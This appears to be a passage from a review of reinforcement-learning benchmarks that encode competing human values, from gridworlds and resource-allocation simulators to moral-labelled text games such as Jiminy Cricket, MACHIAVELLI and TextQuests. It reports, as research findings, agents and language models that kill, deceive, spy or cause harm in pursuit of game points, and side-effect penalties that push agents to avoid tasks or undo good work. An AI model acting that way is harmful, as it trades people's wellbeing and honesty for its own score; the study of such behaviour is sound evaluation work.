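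| Doors | Open the doors and walk through, in 6 moves | Close them behind you, in 8 moves | 10 for leaving a door open |

Sokoban is recognisably the grid by Leike and colleagues, but the penalty for a box in the corner is now 50 instead of 10. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, a problem the firefighters environment also has.

These tasks fit the multi-objective framework, and the agent can now learn how much of one objective it must give up to gain more of another. But low impact is a crude substitute for a moral value. A firefighter who puts out a fire changes the surroundings much more than one who stays at the station. Leike and colleagues had already warned about measuring impact against what would happen if the agent did nothing. When doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, such a measure can lead the agent to avoid its task or to undo its good work afterwards.

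### A curve instead of a threshold

An agent with two rewards still needs a rule for combining them. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tried several rules that prioritise one objective over the other. According to Smith and colleagues, the best of these first raises alignment to a fixed threshold and then maximises task performance. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the agent no longer prioritises alignment once it reaches it.

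Smith and colleagues replaced the threshold with a curve. A maximin rule picks the option whose worst-served objective does best. Their "soft" version leans the same way without ignoring the other objectives. It transforms the expected return on each objective with a function $f$ and adds the results. The most successful function, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0\\[2pt] 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x\le 0\end{cases}$$

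SFELLA gives less weight to each further gain and more to each further loss. Suppose one plan scores 3 on the task and −1 on alignment, and another scores 1 and 0. A plain sum favours the first plan by 2 to 1. SFELLA favours the second, more cautious plan, scoring it 0.69 and the first $1.39 - 1.72 = -0.33$. The first plan would need a task score above 10 to rank higher.

That compromise holds only for small losses. If the first plan scored −5 on alignment, it would need a task score of more than $10^{64}$ to compensate. The units of the rewards therefore matter a great deal. Smith and colleagues designed the curves for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, but the rewards in the four tasks vary far more widely.

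They tested this sensitivity on nine versions of each task: the original, four with the task reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, and four with the alignment reward multiplied by the same factors. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes with SFELLA, one of three other curves, or the threshold. After training, the threshold did about as well as the best curve, so the comparison uses average $R^*$ during learning. The table lists SFELLA's score first and the threshold's second.

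| Task | Original rewards | Task reward × 100 | Alignment reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 5.57 / 2.55 | 5.38 / 2.04 | −4.33 / −0.21 |
| Doors | 4.31 / 4.51 | 4.94 / 4.01 | 2.98 / 2.06 |
| Sokoban | 11.06 / 10.91 | 10.86 / 9.90 | 2.97 / 10.67 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.44 / 26.40 | 27.11 / 27.41 | 16.39 / 17.02 |

SFELLA beat the threshold in 23 of the 36 versions, often by a small margin. Smith and colleagues report averages without any measure of spread. SFELLA did best in Breakable Bottles, winning seven of the nine versions. It coped well when the task reward grew, but badly in three of the four tasks when the alignment reward grew a hundredfold, as expected from an exponential penalty. Smith and colleagues reasonably say that there was no clear best performer. They also say that the threshold did worst at every scale in Breakable Bottles, but by their own figures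 it came last in only three of the nine versions.

The paper's tasks are narrower in scope than its title implies. Smith and colleagues suggest that each objective could represent a moral system or one person's preferences, but every experiment had only two objectives, a job and its side effects. They expect that if an agent has dozens of objectives, nearly every action will harm at least one of them, so an agent following a strict maximin rule will do nothing. They propose that the agent ask a human for help when the curve rules out an action that a plain sum would have selected and no other plan is available.

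### Hunger, thirst and a shared meal

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) extends the code of the DeepMind gridworlds to support several rewards and several agents. Pihlakas argues that AI safety benchmarks have neglected biology and economics, which describe what people need and prefer. Neither science supports the assumption that more of a good thing is always better.

The suite has eight main environments. In the published experiments, each is a 7 × 7 map whose outer ring is wall, and a test episode lasts 400 steps.

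| Environment | What is on the map | What the agent is scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Danger Tiles | Food, harmful tiles | Food, injury |
| Predators | Food, predators that wander at random | Food, injury |
| Food Homeostasis | Food | Food, too little food, too much food |
| Food Sustainability | Food that regrows | Food |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | Food, drink | The same three scores for food and for drink |
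| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold | The same, with gold coins | The same six scores, gold |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver | The same, with silver coins | The same seven scores, silver |
| Food Sharing | One food tile, two agents | Cooperation, food, too little food, movement |

A ninth environment, Food Unbounded, only checks that an agent can find food and eat.

Homeostasis is the tendency of a living body to keep quantities such as water or temperature within a healthy range. In Food Homeostasis, the agent can observe how much food is in its body. With $h$ for that amount and $L$ and $U$ for the lower and upper limits, a simple penalty of this kind is

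$$\text{penalty}(h)=\begin{cases}L-h & \text{if } h<L\\ 0 & \text{if } L\le h\le U\\ h-U & \text{if } h>U\end{cases}$$

Eating also earns a positive score, so an agent that has learned only that food is good will tend to keep eating past the upper limit. When drink is added, the agent has to leave the food in time to reach the water, because eating doesn't reduce thirst.

Gold and silver have no upper limit. Pihlakas treats them as performance objectives with diminishing returns, so each extra coin is worth less than the last. If the score for each metal were $\ln(n+1)$ for $n$ coins, eight gold coins and no silver would score 2.20, while four of each would score 3.22. Simply counting coins would give both collections the same score. Food and drink are safety objectives, and no number of coins should make up for neglecting them. Pihlakas describes such objectives as soft constraints, meaning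 that an agent may trade them away a little, but their weight should rise steeply as the shortfall grows.

The baselines include an agent that moves at random and one that follows handwritten rules. Pihlakas also trained three learning algorithms for about a million steps each and ran the language model GPT-4o-mini, which learned from a single training episode in its message history. The table gives average totals on layouts that the learners had not seen in training. DQN is a deep-learning version of Q-learning, and the table shows its simplest configuration.

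| Environment | Random | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Danger Tiles | −1.15 | 19.47 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | −3.81 | 19.00 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
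| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Food Sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini perform almost perfectly when more food is always better. When they also have to stop eating, they do no better than an agent moving at random. A few handwritten rules are enough for a positive score, so the task is possible and the failure is due to the learners.

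It is unclear what kind of failure this is. Two versions of A2C on a fixed layout scored exactly the same as GPT-4o-mini, −92.75, which suggests that all three fell into the same extreme behaviour. They may have eaten without stopping or hardly eaten at all. The environment records the two penalties separately, but the published tables give only the total, so the distinction that separate scores are meant to show is lost. None of the three learning algorithms is a multi-objective method. For budget reasons, GPT-4o-mini had only one test episode per environment, so its −67.25 with the predators is the result of a single bad run and not a reliable average.

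Food Sustainability tests restraint over time. Food regrows in random places, but it regrows more slowly when little is left and stops once it is all gone. No other tile can spread while the agent is eating. The random agent scores best because it takes a while to find its first meal, and by then food has grown all over the map. The agent that follows handwritten rules eats at once and scores 0.64. The environment doesn't score sustainability separately. Eating now competes with eating later, and a single long-term reward for food could represent the whole problem.

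Food Sharing comes closest to a moral conflict. Two agents need food from the same tile. The food never runs out, but only one agent can eat at a time. Each agent earns cooperation points when the other eats, so it has to weigh its own hunger against stepping aside. There is no penalty for overeating, so a greedy agent loses only the cooperation points. DQN averaged −81.79 when the layout changed between episodes and −5.50 when it stayed the same. On changing layouts, only GPT-4o-mini (11.35) and the handwritten rules scored above zero.

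The cooperation score has a weakness similar to the off-switch grid's. It depends on whether the other agent eats, not on whether anyone made room for it, so an agent that has wandered off and can't find the food earns the same points as one that waits its turn.

### Are food and water values at all?

Hunger and thirst are not moral values. Nobody acts wrongly by drinking too little, and in most of the suite only the agent is harmed. Cooperation is the suite's one clear human value under the rule used earlier to count values in the MORL libraries. It competes with the agent's own appetite, much as civility competes with getting to work.

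Pihlakas defends the choice mainly by pointing to the form of the trade-offs. An excess in one need can't make up for a deficit in another, and adding up rewards would be right only if the needs were perfect substitutes. The same is plausibly true of moral values, such as privacy and safety in the hospital robot example. Pihlakas also calls the single-agent environments "proto-cooperative", because an agent that can detect when it has enough should more readily leave something for others. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't test whether training on hunger improves sharing. The small maps also make it easier to tell what an agent has failed at, because they contain fewer distractions.

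The argument from form is persuasive within limits, and designers of moral environments could use it in part. Some virtues have an upper limit. Aristotle, for example, described courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness. In the firefighters environment, a proximity score that levelled off once the fire service had done enough would remove the incentive to take unnecessary steps against the fire.

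Pihlakas plans to add objectives representing "various universal human values". The program defines when the simulated stomach is full, but people disagree about what a value such as privacy requires, and the suite's fixed limits don't account for this disagreement.

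## How do resource-allocation environments make values compete?

In resource-allocation environments, people or purposes compete for a limited supply of something, such as energy, water, road space or a city's supplies. Giving more to one leaves less for another, so the designer doesn't need to add a penalty to create conflict. Two agents that need food from the same tile, for example, compete because only one can eat at a time. The designer still has to decide how to measure the benefit, and that choice can create or remove a moral conflict.

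### Ten units for two people

Suppose Anna needs 4 units of energy and Ben needs 16, but only 10 are available. The table shows the fraction of each person's need that each division meets. Equality is 1 minus the Hoover index, which is the share of the total that would have to move from the better-off to the worse-off to make everyone equal.

| Units for Anna and Ben | Anna | Ben | Total | Equality | Worst-off |
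|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The first division has the highest total, because one unit meets a quarter of Anna's need but only a sixteenth of Ben's. The third is best for the worst-off person. The third and fourth divisions score the same on equality, even though the fourth leaves half of the energy unused. Giving both people the same number of units is the least equal option, and it wastes a unit that Anna doesn't need.

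Maximizing total benefit conflicts with helping the worst-off person here because benefit is measured as the fraction of each person's need that is met. If the designer counted units used instead, the first and third divisions would both total 10, and helping Ben would not lower the total. Scarcity guarantees that Anna and Ben compete, but whether total benefit competes with fairness depends on how benefit is measured.

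Adding up daily equality scores can give a different result from scoring equality over the whole week. A daily equality reward suits heating homes in January, when nobody can wait a day, but it discourages neighbours from taking turns to water their gardens.

### Conflicts between people and conflicts between values

Anna and Ben may hold exactly the same values and still compete for energy, because both want a warm home and there isn't enough to heat two. An official who has to choose between the highest total benefit and the best outcome for the worst-off faces a conflict between values, even if she has no stake in the result.

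A vector with two rewards could contain Anna's comfort and Ben's comfort, or total comfort and equality. A MORL algorithm would treat both vectors the same way, but the weights mean different things. Giving 0.7 to the first entry expresses favouritism towards Anna in the first case and a moral priority for total comfort over equality in the second.

The water reservoir environment in MO-Gymnasium combines the two kinds of conflict in one vector of four rewards, without labeling which is which. Two of the rewards are for avoiding floods upstream and downstream, so they concern the same value, safety, for people in different places. The other two are for supplying water and electricity, which are different goods that the same household may want.

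Keeping the two kinds apart takes a table with a row for each person and a column for each value. Felten and colleagues use this form in MOMAland, where the return of a joint policy (one policy per agent) is a matrix. For two agents and two objectives it is

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \begin{pmatrix} v_{1,1} & v_{1,2} \\ v_{2,1} & v_{2,2} \end{pmatrix}$$

where $v_{i,k}$ is what agent $i$ gets on objective $k$. Adding up each column gives a vector of totals, which is all that a single-agent algorithm can use. MOMAland includes a piece of code that does this conversion by summing or averaging the agents' vectors.

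The conversion adds up the agents' rewards for each objective, so it loses the record of which agent received what. In a hypothetical round of MOMAland's item-gathering task, one agent collects 4 red and 3 blue items while the other collects a single blue one. In another round, each agent collects 2 of each colour. Both rounds give the vector (4,4), and no later choice of weights or algorithm can recover the difference. A designer who wants fairness as an objective therefore has to calculate it before adding up the agents' rewards.

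Learning is harder for the algorithms when each agent's rewards are kept separate. Felten and colleagues describe an extension of Pareto dominance in which one joint policy dominates another if no agent does worse on any objective and at least one agent does better on at least one objective. This rule does little to ensure fairness. In the energy example, it rules out giving Anna more than she needs but permits splits of 4 and 6, 2 and 8, and 0 and 10. Felten and colleagues know of few methods that can find all undominated joint policies when each agent has its own rewards and nobody knows the agents' priorities. The notable one they cite works only for games with additional structure, such as symmetry.

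### Crowded beaches and congested roads

Some of MOMAland's allocation tasks contain conflicts between people who have the same priorities. In one version of the beach problem, 50 tourists choose among five sections with room for three people each. All of them give equal weight to avoiding crowds and to having a good mix of visitors, but they can't all have a quiet section.

Felten and colleagues trained the tourists independently under two reward schemes, one based on each tourist's own section and one on the whole beach. The tourists did better with the whole-beach reward. Even so, they scored higher early on, while still exploring, than later, because they couldn't maintain the good arrangements they had found by chance.

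In the route-choice task, 4,200 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination. They can take one of two ordinary routes, or a third that uses a shortcut between them. Drivers who care only about time all take the shortcut, and the average journey takes 18 units of time. If they ignored the shortcut and split equally between the other two routes, the average would be 15. No driver has a reason to change alone, so the worse outcome persists. (This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everybody slower.)

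The second objective, money, can resolve the conflict. Drivers pay a marginal-cost toll, which charges them for the delay they cause others. When every driver gave the toll a weight of at least 0.5, the population settled on the average of 15, and even a weight of 0.1 reduced the delay. The two objectives are formally time and money, but the main conflict is between drivers. The toll works because it includes the harm a driver causes others in that driver's own reward vector.

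A designer could use the same method for a moral value by replacing the toll with a reward for considerate driving. Relabelling the existing toll as a moral value would be misleading. A driver may give money a high weight because she is poor, regardless of how much she cares about other people.

### A city without residents

*GraphAllocBench* is themed on city planning and mentions congestion, economic growth and sustainability as demands that compete for limited resources. Its simulator, CityPlannerEnv, has resources such as water, food and labour, and demands such as a food bank. A graph connects each demand to the resources it requires. The resource in shortest supply limits production, so if a meal takes one unit of food and one of labour, ten units of food and six of labour make six meals.

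At each step, the agent adds one unit of production for one demand, removes one, or changes nothing. Adding a unit takes resources from a common pool, and removing it returns them. The agent observes the current allocation and the weights on the objectives.

Each objective is a formula applied to the amounts produced. The baseline, problem 0, has two demands that both need every resource. Leaving out a tiny constant, its objectives are

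$$J_0 = 10\ln(P_0+1), \qquad J_1 = 10\ln(P_1+1)$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the units produced for each demand. If the resources are enough for ten units, an even split scores 17.9 on both objectives, while putting everything into the first scores 24.0 and 0. As with Pihlakas's gold and silver coins, diminishing returns make compromises attractive, so the front has no dents.

Other problems change the formulas, the graph or the size, up to 100 demands with five objectives. Not all of them rely on scarcity. In problem 1c, the first objective is

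$$J_0 = -P_0 + \frac{20}{1+e^{P_1-3}}$$

which falls with every unit of either good and is highest when the city produces nothing. The second objective rewards production of the second good, but only from the sixth unit onwards. An agent that makes five units lowers the first objective from 19.1 to 2.4 and still scores zero on the second. This is a good test of whether an algorithm can cope with a dented front, though the formula creates the conflict and the city would have it even with unlimited resources.

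None of the objectives counts as a human value under the rule used earlier for the MORL libraries, because they have numbers instead of names. Problem 0 would be easy to relabel. If its two demands were a food bank and a clinic, the objectives could be called nourishment and health, and the diminishing returns would make sense. Problem 1b would be much harder to relabel because its objectives contain sine waves, and well-being is unlikely to rise and fall repeatedly as a food bank serves more meals.

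The bigger obstacle to relabelling is that the simulator doesn't model the city's residents. It records how many meals the food bank produces but not who eats them, so renaming an existing objective can't make it measure fairness. Objectives can depend on any combination of the amounts produced, so a user could treat each demand as a neighbourhood and write a new objective for equality between them, but this would be a new problem with no published baseline.

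The benchmark tests agents that take the weights as an input and are supposed to adapt their plan to them. It uses three scores:

- the hypervolume of the agent's plans, as a fraction of the best possible
- the proportion of its plans that none of its other plans dominates
- an ordering score, which checks whether the result on an objective rises as its weight rises from 0 to 1

The table gives average results for an agent based on PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, after a million training steps. The agent learned from a smoothed version of the Chebyshev formula instead of a weighted sum.

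| Problem | Hypervolume ratio | Undominated plans | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1c, dented front | 0.230 | 0.215 | 0.945 |
| 2b, local optima | 0.605 | 0.554 | 0.896 |
| 3b, five objectives and a dented front | 0.301 | 0.014 | 0.866 |
| 4a, five objectives and a varied graph | 0.829 | 0.017 | 0.854 |

Problem 4a shows why one score isn't enough. The agent covered 83% of the best possible hypervolume, but fewer than 2% of its plans were undominated. A council that entered its priorities and asked for one plan would almost certainly get one that was worse than another of the agent's plans on at least one objective and better on none.

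The two newer scores have their own weakness, because neither penalizes an agent that ignores the weights and always returns the same plan. The published procedure gives a full ordering score when the result on an objective never changes, so this agent would score 1 for ordering. It would also score 1 for undominated plans, since identical plans don't dominate each other. Only the hypervolume could reveal the problem.

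The PPO agent had a higher hypervolume than PD-MORL, an earlier method, on 15 of the 16 problems where both were run. The exception was problem 2b, where PPO scored 0.605 and PD-MORL scored 0.834. The comparison favours PPO, because its developers searched thoroughly for good settings but ran PD-MORL with settings adapted from the original. On problem 6a, one of those with 100 demands, a network designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 3.3 million to 12.9 million but lowered the ordering score from 0.88 to 0.68, meaning that the agent found better plans but matched them less reliably to the weights.

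### An energy grid with moral values

The environment that most closely links allocation to named values is a simulated electricity grid. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes a neighbourhood of households, offices and a school that share the output of a small hydroelectric plant. Each building also has a battery and produces a little of its own energy. The smaller version has 26 buildings and the larger one has 100. Both use American consumption data to set the buildings' hourly needs.

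Every building is an agent. It observes 11 numbers, of which eight are visible to all agents, such as the hour and the energy available, and three are private, such as the charge in its battery. It then sets six quantities, including how much energy to consume from the grid, take from its battery, and buy from or sell to the national network. Energy from the national network pollutes more. The designers made local energy scarce most of the time, so the buildings will probably consume too much if they all try to be comfortable.

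The rewards cover three concerns: equity, avoiding over-consumption, and comfort. Comfort may not look like a moral value, and the paper defends it by pointing to hedonism in Schwartz's theory of basic values. Equity compares the grid with an imaginary one in which the building did not act:

$$R_{eq}(i) = \big(1-\text{Hoover}(\text{all comforts})\big) - \big(1-\text{Hoover}(\text{all comforts except } i\text{'s})\big)$$

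Suppose three buildings have comforts of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Equality is 0.83 with all three and 1 without the first, so the most comfortable building receives the difference, −0.17, and the others receive 0, which seems fair. If the comforts are instead 0.5, 1 and 1, the building with too little receives −0.13 and its neighbours each receive +0.03. This penalty gives the deprived building a reason to consume more, but it also punishes it for a shortage that its neighbours may have caused.

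The formula for over-consumption appears to contain a sign error. The text describes another comparison of the grid with and without the building, but the printed formula subtracts both amounts of over-consumption from 1 instead of taking their difference. If the neighbourhood over-consumes 20% of its energy and one building uses none, that building would score 1 under the described rule but gets 0.6 from the printed formula.

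The study combined the concerns in several ways and trained four algorithms on each combination. QSOM, the one it recommends, groups similar situations and actions so that a simple table can store their returns. DDPG is a deep-learning method, and MADDPG extends it to several agents. The results table shows average scores for the smaller neighbourhood when its needs are the same every day.

| Reward | QSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
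|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Avoiding over-consumption | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Weighted sum: 0.8 over-consumption, 0.2 comfort | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Product of over-consumption and comfort | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Concerns that change twice during the run | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The near-perfect equity scores are little evidence that the buildings were comfortable, because equal discomfort scores as high as equal comfort. The weighted sum is also hard to interpret, since the neighbourhood would score 0.91 with no over-consumption and a comfort of only 0.55.

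The product is more informative because, if both parts lie between 0 and 1, as they appear to, an average product of 0.85 means that each part averaged at least 0.85. The buildings were therefore fairly comfortable without much over-consumption, and the conflict was milder than the designed scarcity suggests, possibly because the buildings could buy from the national network, since neither formula includes pollution.

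In the last row, the reward initially covers only over-consumption. Equity is added after 2,000 steps and comfort after 6,000, resembling a change in society's priorities. QSOM performed best, with a larger lead over DDPG than on the fixed rewards. Few environments test such changes, although handling them is one of the main reasons for keeping values separate.

*AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) replaced fixed formulas with judging agents, and its code was published with a test environment. Each agent judges the learner's behaviour by one moral value, using a graph of arguments for and against that behaviour. People can dispute these arguments more easily than a coefficient. The framework then turns the judgement into a number and combines it with the reward for the main task (Alcaraz, 2026, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*), so the learner still receives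 only one number.

### When is a shortage a dilemma?

The sum of the hospital robot's privacy and safety scores did not show which value the robot had neglected. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Rémy Chaput's thesis, points out that every way of combining scores has this problem. Taking the minimum, for example, gives (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) the same score. An agent that receives only the combined score may pick between such options at random, without any sign that it has made a moral choice.

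Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin therefore keep the judges' scores as a vector in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*. Their method first explores with several sets of weights. For four moral values, it uses five sets. One weights the values equally, and each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and about 0.03 to each of the rest. These weights only help the agent discover a wide range of actions and don't determine which action it takes once it is in use.

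That decision depends on thresholds the user sets. For each value, the agent divides the return it expects from an action by the return it would expect if every reward were the maximum. A user might accept at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. The agent acts by itself if some action meets either condition. Otherwise, the situation counts as a dilemma and the agent asks the user.

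Suppose one available action satisfies two values at 70% and 55%, and another at 85% and 40%. A user who finds neither acceptable has a dilemma, but a neighbour who accepts 50% on both values doesn't, and the neighbour's agent takes the first action without asking. To settle a dilemma, the user chooses an action and specifies the circumstances in which the choice applies, such as winter evenings when little energy is available. The agent repeats the choice whenever a dilemma arises in those circumstances. Users therefore don't have to express their morals as weights, whose effect on behaviour is hard to predict. In tests on the smart grid, Chaput and colleagues found that the method discovered actions for various trade-offs and quickly learned to settle dilemmas, which reduced the demands on users.

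Their definition also covers situations in which the values don't conflict. In a drought, for example, the best action might reach 50% on both ecology and well-being, with every alternative worse on both. The first user's thresholds would make this a dilemma, but the method removes dominated actions before it shows the options, so the user would see only one. Energy is short, but the same action is best however the user ranks the two values.

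The method also settles dilemmas for one user at a time. Anna and Ben could each tell their agent to put comfort first on cold evenings. The agents would then have clear, identical priorities, but they would still have only ten units of energy to share.

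## Do text games with moral labels fill the gap?

In a text game, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command or picks one from a list, and reads what happens next. Many of these games let the player lie, steal and kill. Researchers have labelled such moments in two large collections, Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI, to compare an agent's conduct with its game score. Several groups have reused both, which makes them the best counterexample to the claim that benchmarks with human values are scarce. Both are large and draw on human judgement, but their usual scores measure the trade-off between morality and winning, and seldom the trade-offs between different values.

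### From events to scores in Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) adds moral labels to 25 adventure games by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. Student co-authors learned the games' programming language, spent six months reading the source code, which runs to more than 400,000 lines, and attached 3,712 labels to the places where something morally significant happens. Because the labels are in the code, they also cover actions that human players may never have tried.

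Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2, and lying or trespassing a 1. A failed attempt is rated one degree lower, but never below 1. In the circus mystery *Ballyhoo*, an agent tries to take a blind guard's glasses. The game neither rewards nor punishes this, but the label marks it as harm to others with a severity of 1.

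The labels are *pro tanto*, a term from moral philosophy meaning that an act counts as bad if it is bad in some respect, even if something else outweighs it. This should suit MORL well, since it keeps moral considerations separate and leaves the weighing for later. But the main score, Immorality, combines them by adding up the degrees of all harm to others and ignoring good deeds. Three thefts therefore score the same as two killings, and an agent that kills a kidnapper to save a child scores the same as one that kills a passer-by. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that users can choose other weights, such as counting murder a hundred times as heavily as theft.

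### Do other people agree with the labels?

To check the labels, two annotators independently classified 42 scenes from three of the games. They always agreed on whether a scene was good or bad and for whom, and they gave the same full label, including the degree, 95% of the time.

A larger check went less well. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed each of 210 labelled scenes, along with the 15 turns before it, to five trained crowdworkers.

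| The crowdworkers' judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| The scene is morally significant | 81% |
| Same verdict as the label on good or bad | 67% |
| Same verdict, and same view of who is affected | 50% |
| Same full label, including the degree | 24% |

The two checks measure different things. The annotators applied a shared list of examples to events in the code, so their 95% shows that the list is clear. The crowdworkers saw each event in its story, where a break-in may look justified. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed on whether an event was good or bad 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30.

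Ammanabrolu and colleagues used only the good-or-bad part of each label and dropped the degrees. That is sensible, since the degrees are the part people agree on least. But a designer who wants to weigh values against each other needs the degrees, because they make murder count for more than theft.

### The first agents barely got into the games

Hendrycks and colleagues started agents at five points in each game, from the beginning to 80% of the way through an expert's walkthrough. Their baseline, CALM, uses a small language model to suggest commands and learns which ones earn points. They then added an "artificial conscience", a second language model that checks each command and in effect bans those it rates as immoral.

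| Player | Share of remaining score earned | Immorality |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among suggested commands | 0.9% | 2.75 |
| CALM | 3.7% | 3.13 |
| CALM with a conscience | 3.6% | 1.90 |
| CALM with the true labels as its conscience | 3.5% | 0.13 |
| Human expert | 100% | 14.12 |

The conscience reduced Immorality by 39%. The paper's tables do not support the 64% given in its text. In 2022, Ammanabrolu and colleagues reported a further improvement with GALAD, an agent that learns to avoid suggesting harmful commands in the first place. It showed 25% less harmful behaviour than strong earlier methods and 4% better task performance.

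The agents could behave better with almost no loss of points, probably because they were so far from the Pareto front that they could improve on one objective without losing on the other. The expert's results suggest that the objectives do conflict further into the games. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts, yet they average 14.12 for immorality, and 17.2% of their point-earning actions are immoral. The conflict also varies from game to game. The expert solved *Deadline*, a detective story, without harming anyone, but scored 37.6 for immorality in *Zork II*.

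### MACHIAVELLI separates the kinds of harm

MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023) is much larger. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes, with the player choosing from a list of actions. The labels distinguish 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, killing, stealing, spying and unfairness. They also cover four kinds of power (physical energy, money, social influence and influence over others' well-being) and disutility (a loss of well-being for other characters).

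Mujtaba and colleagues scored their agents against gold-standard labels that combine the judgements of several experts. Here too, people disagreed about some scenes, and the team left out records without a crowdworker consensus when they trained classifiers to predict the labels.

The violation score counts the scenes in which an agent breaks a rule. Disutility counts the scenes in which others lose well-being, regardless of how much they lose. Each count is scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The table gives averages for ten test games.

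| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained for points, with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, half steered by classifiers | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Fully steered by classifiers | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2, told to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |
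| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

Training for points alone makes conduct worse. Mujtaba and colleagues present steering after training as the better remedy, but the agent that had a conscience during training did better on these totals. It kept 93% of the points and avoided about nine tenths of the violations that training for points alone had added. Half steering lost nearly half of the points for slightly fewer violations. However, steering doesn't require retraining the agent, and it lets users target one kind of harm. Full steering away from killing halved the killing score to 50, compared with 102 for the agent with a conscience.

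The Llama 2 results are weak evidence about language models in general, because Mujtaba and colleagues used a small model from 2023 that earned barely more points than random choice. Its behavior was mostly that of an agent making little progress in the games.

### Newer language models in the old games

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) again used the Infocom games, this time to test 22 language models. Each model played every game for up to 500 steps, once with the official hint booklets and once without, and could return to any earlier point in the game. *TextQuests* replaced the games' own points with the share of essential milestones reached. It used the existing moral labels to calculate a Harm score, the sum of the degrees of all harmful actions. The models were prompted to finish the game and given no moral instructions, so part of the scoring was hidden from them,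 as in the safety gridworlds.

| Model, with hints | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 25.6 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 29.8% | 10.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7% | 7.0 |

These models are from 2025, but they got far enough for a meaningful comparison. Grok 4 and o3 made about the same progress, while Grok 4 did nearly twice as much harm, so the difference can't be due to one of them getting stuck early. There was only one run per game in each setting, so small differences may be noise.

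Low harm alone is a poor sign of good conduct, since Llama 4 Scout did the least harm and hardly progressed. High harm can also result from a long run with little progress. When Phan and colleagues extended Gemini 2.5 Pro's run without hints from 500 to 800 steps, its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, but its Harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. They recommend dividing the Harm score by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

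The labels have since become part of even broader scores. A late-2025 safety index in AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* averages MACHIAVELLI and TextQuests Harm with tests of jailbreak resistance, overconfidence and lying under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest among frontier models at the time, with an average of 33.6. The average may help a reader who wants a quick ranking, but it doesn't show how a model trades honesty against preventing harm.

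### Can one value compete with another?

The case for counting these games as multi-value benchmarks depends mainly on MACHIAVELLI. Each label in Jiminy Cricket is a vector with separate entries for harm to others, harm to oneself, good to others and good to oneself. These entries record who gains or loses, so murder and theft both count as harm to others. Each of the 3,712 labels comes with a description of the scene, so someone could sort them by value, and Hendrycks and colleagues invite others to relabel the scenes under different moral frameworks.

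MACHIAVELLI needs no such sorting, because it has separate labels for deception, killing, stealing and spying, which violate honesty, life, property and privacy. Some of these values compete. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents steered towards less killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, and vice versa. They suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one, such as lying to someone instead of killing them. Other labels overlap heavily, especially killing and physical harm, so the 18 labels represent far fewer than 18 independent values.

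The standard comparisons make little use of this. They plot game points against violations, which has the same structure as the Public Civility Game on a much larger scale. Vishwanath and colleagues included both MACHIAVELLI and GALAD in their review of machine ethics but listed neither among the works that use MORL.

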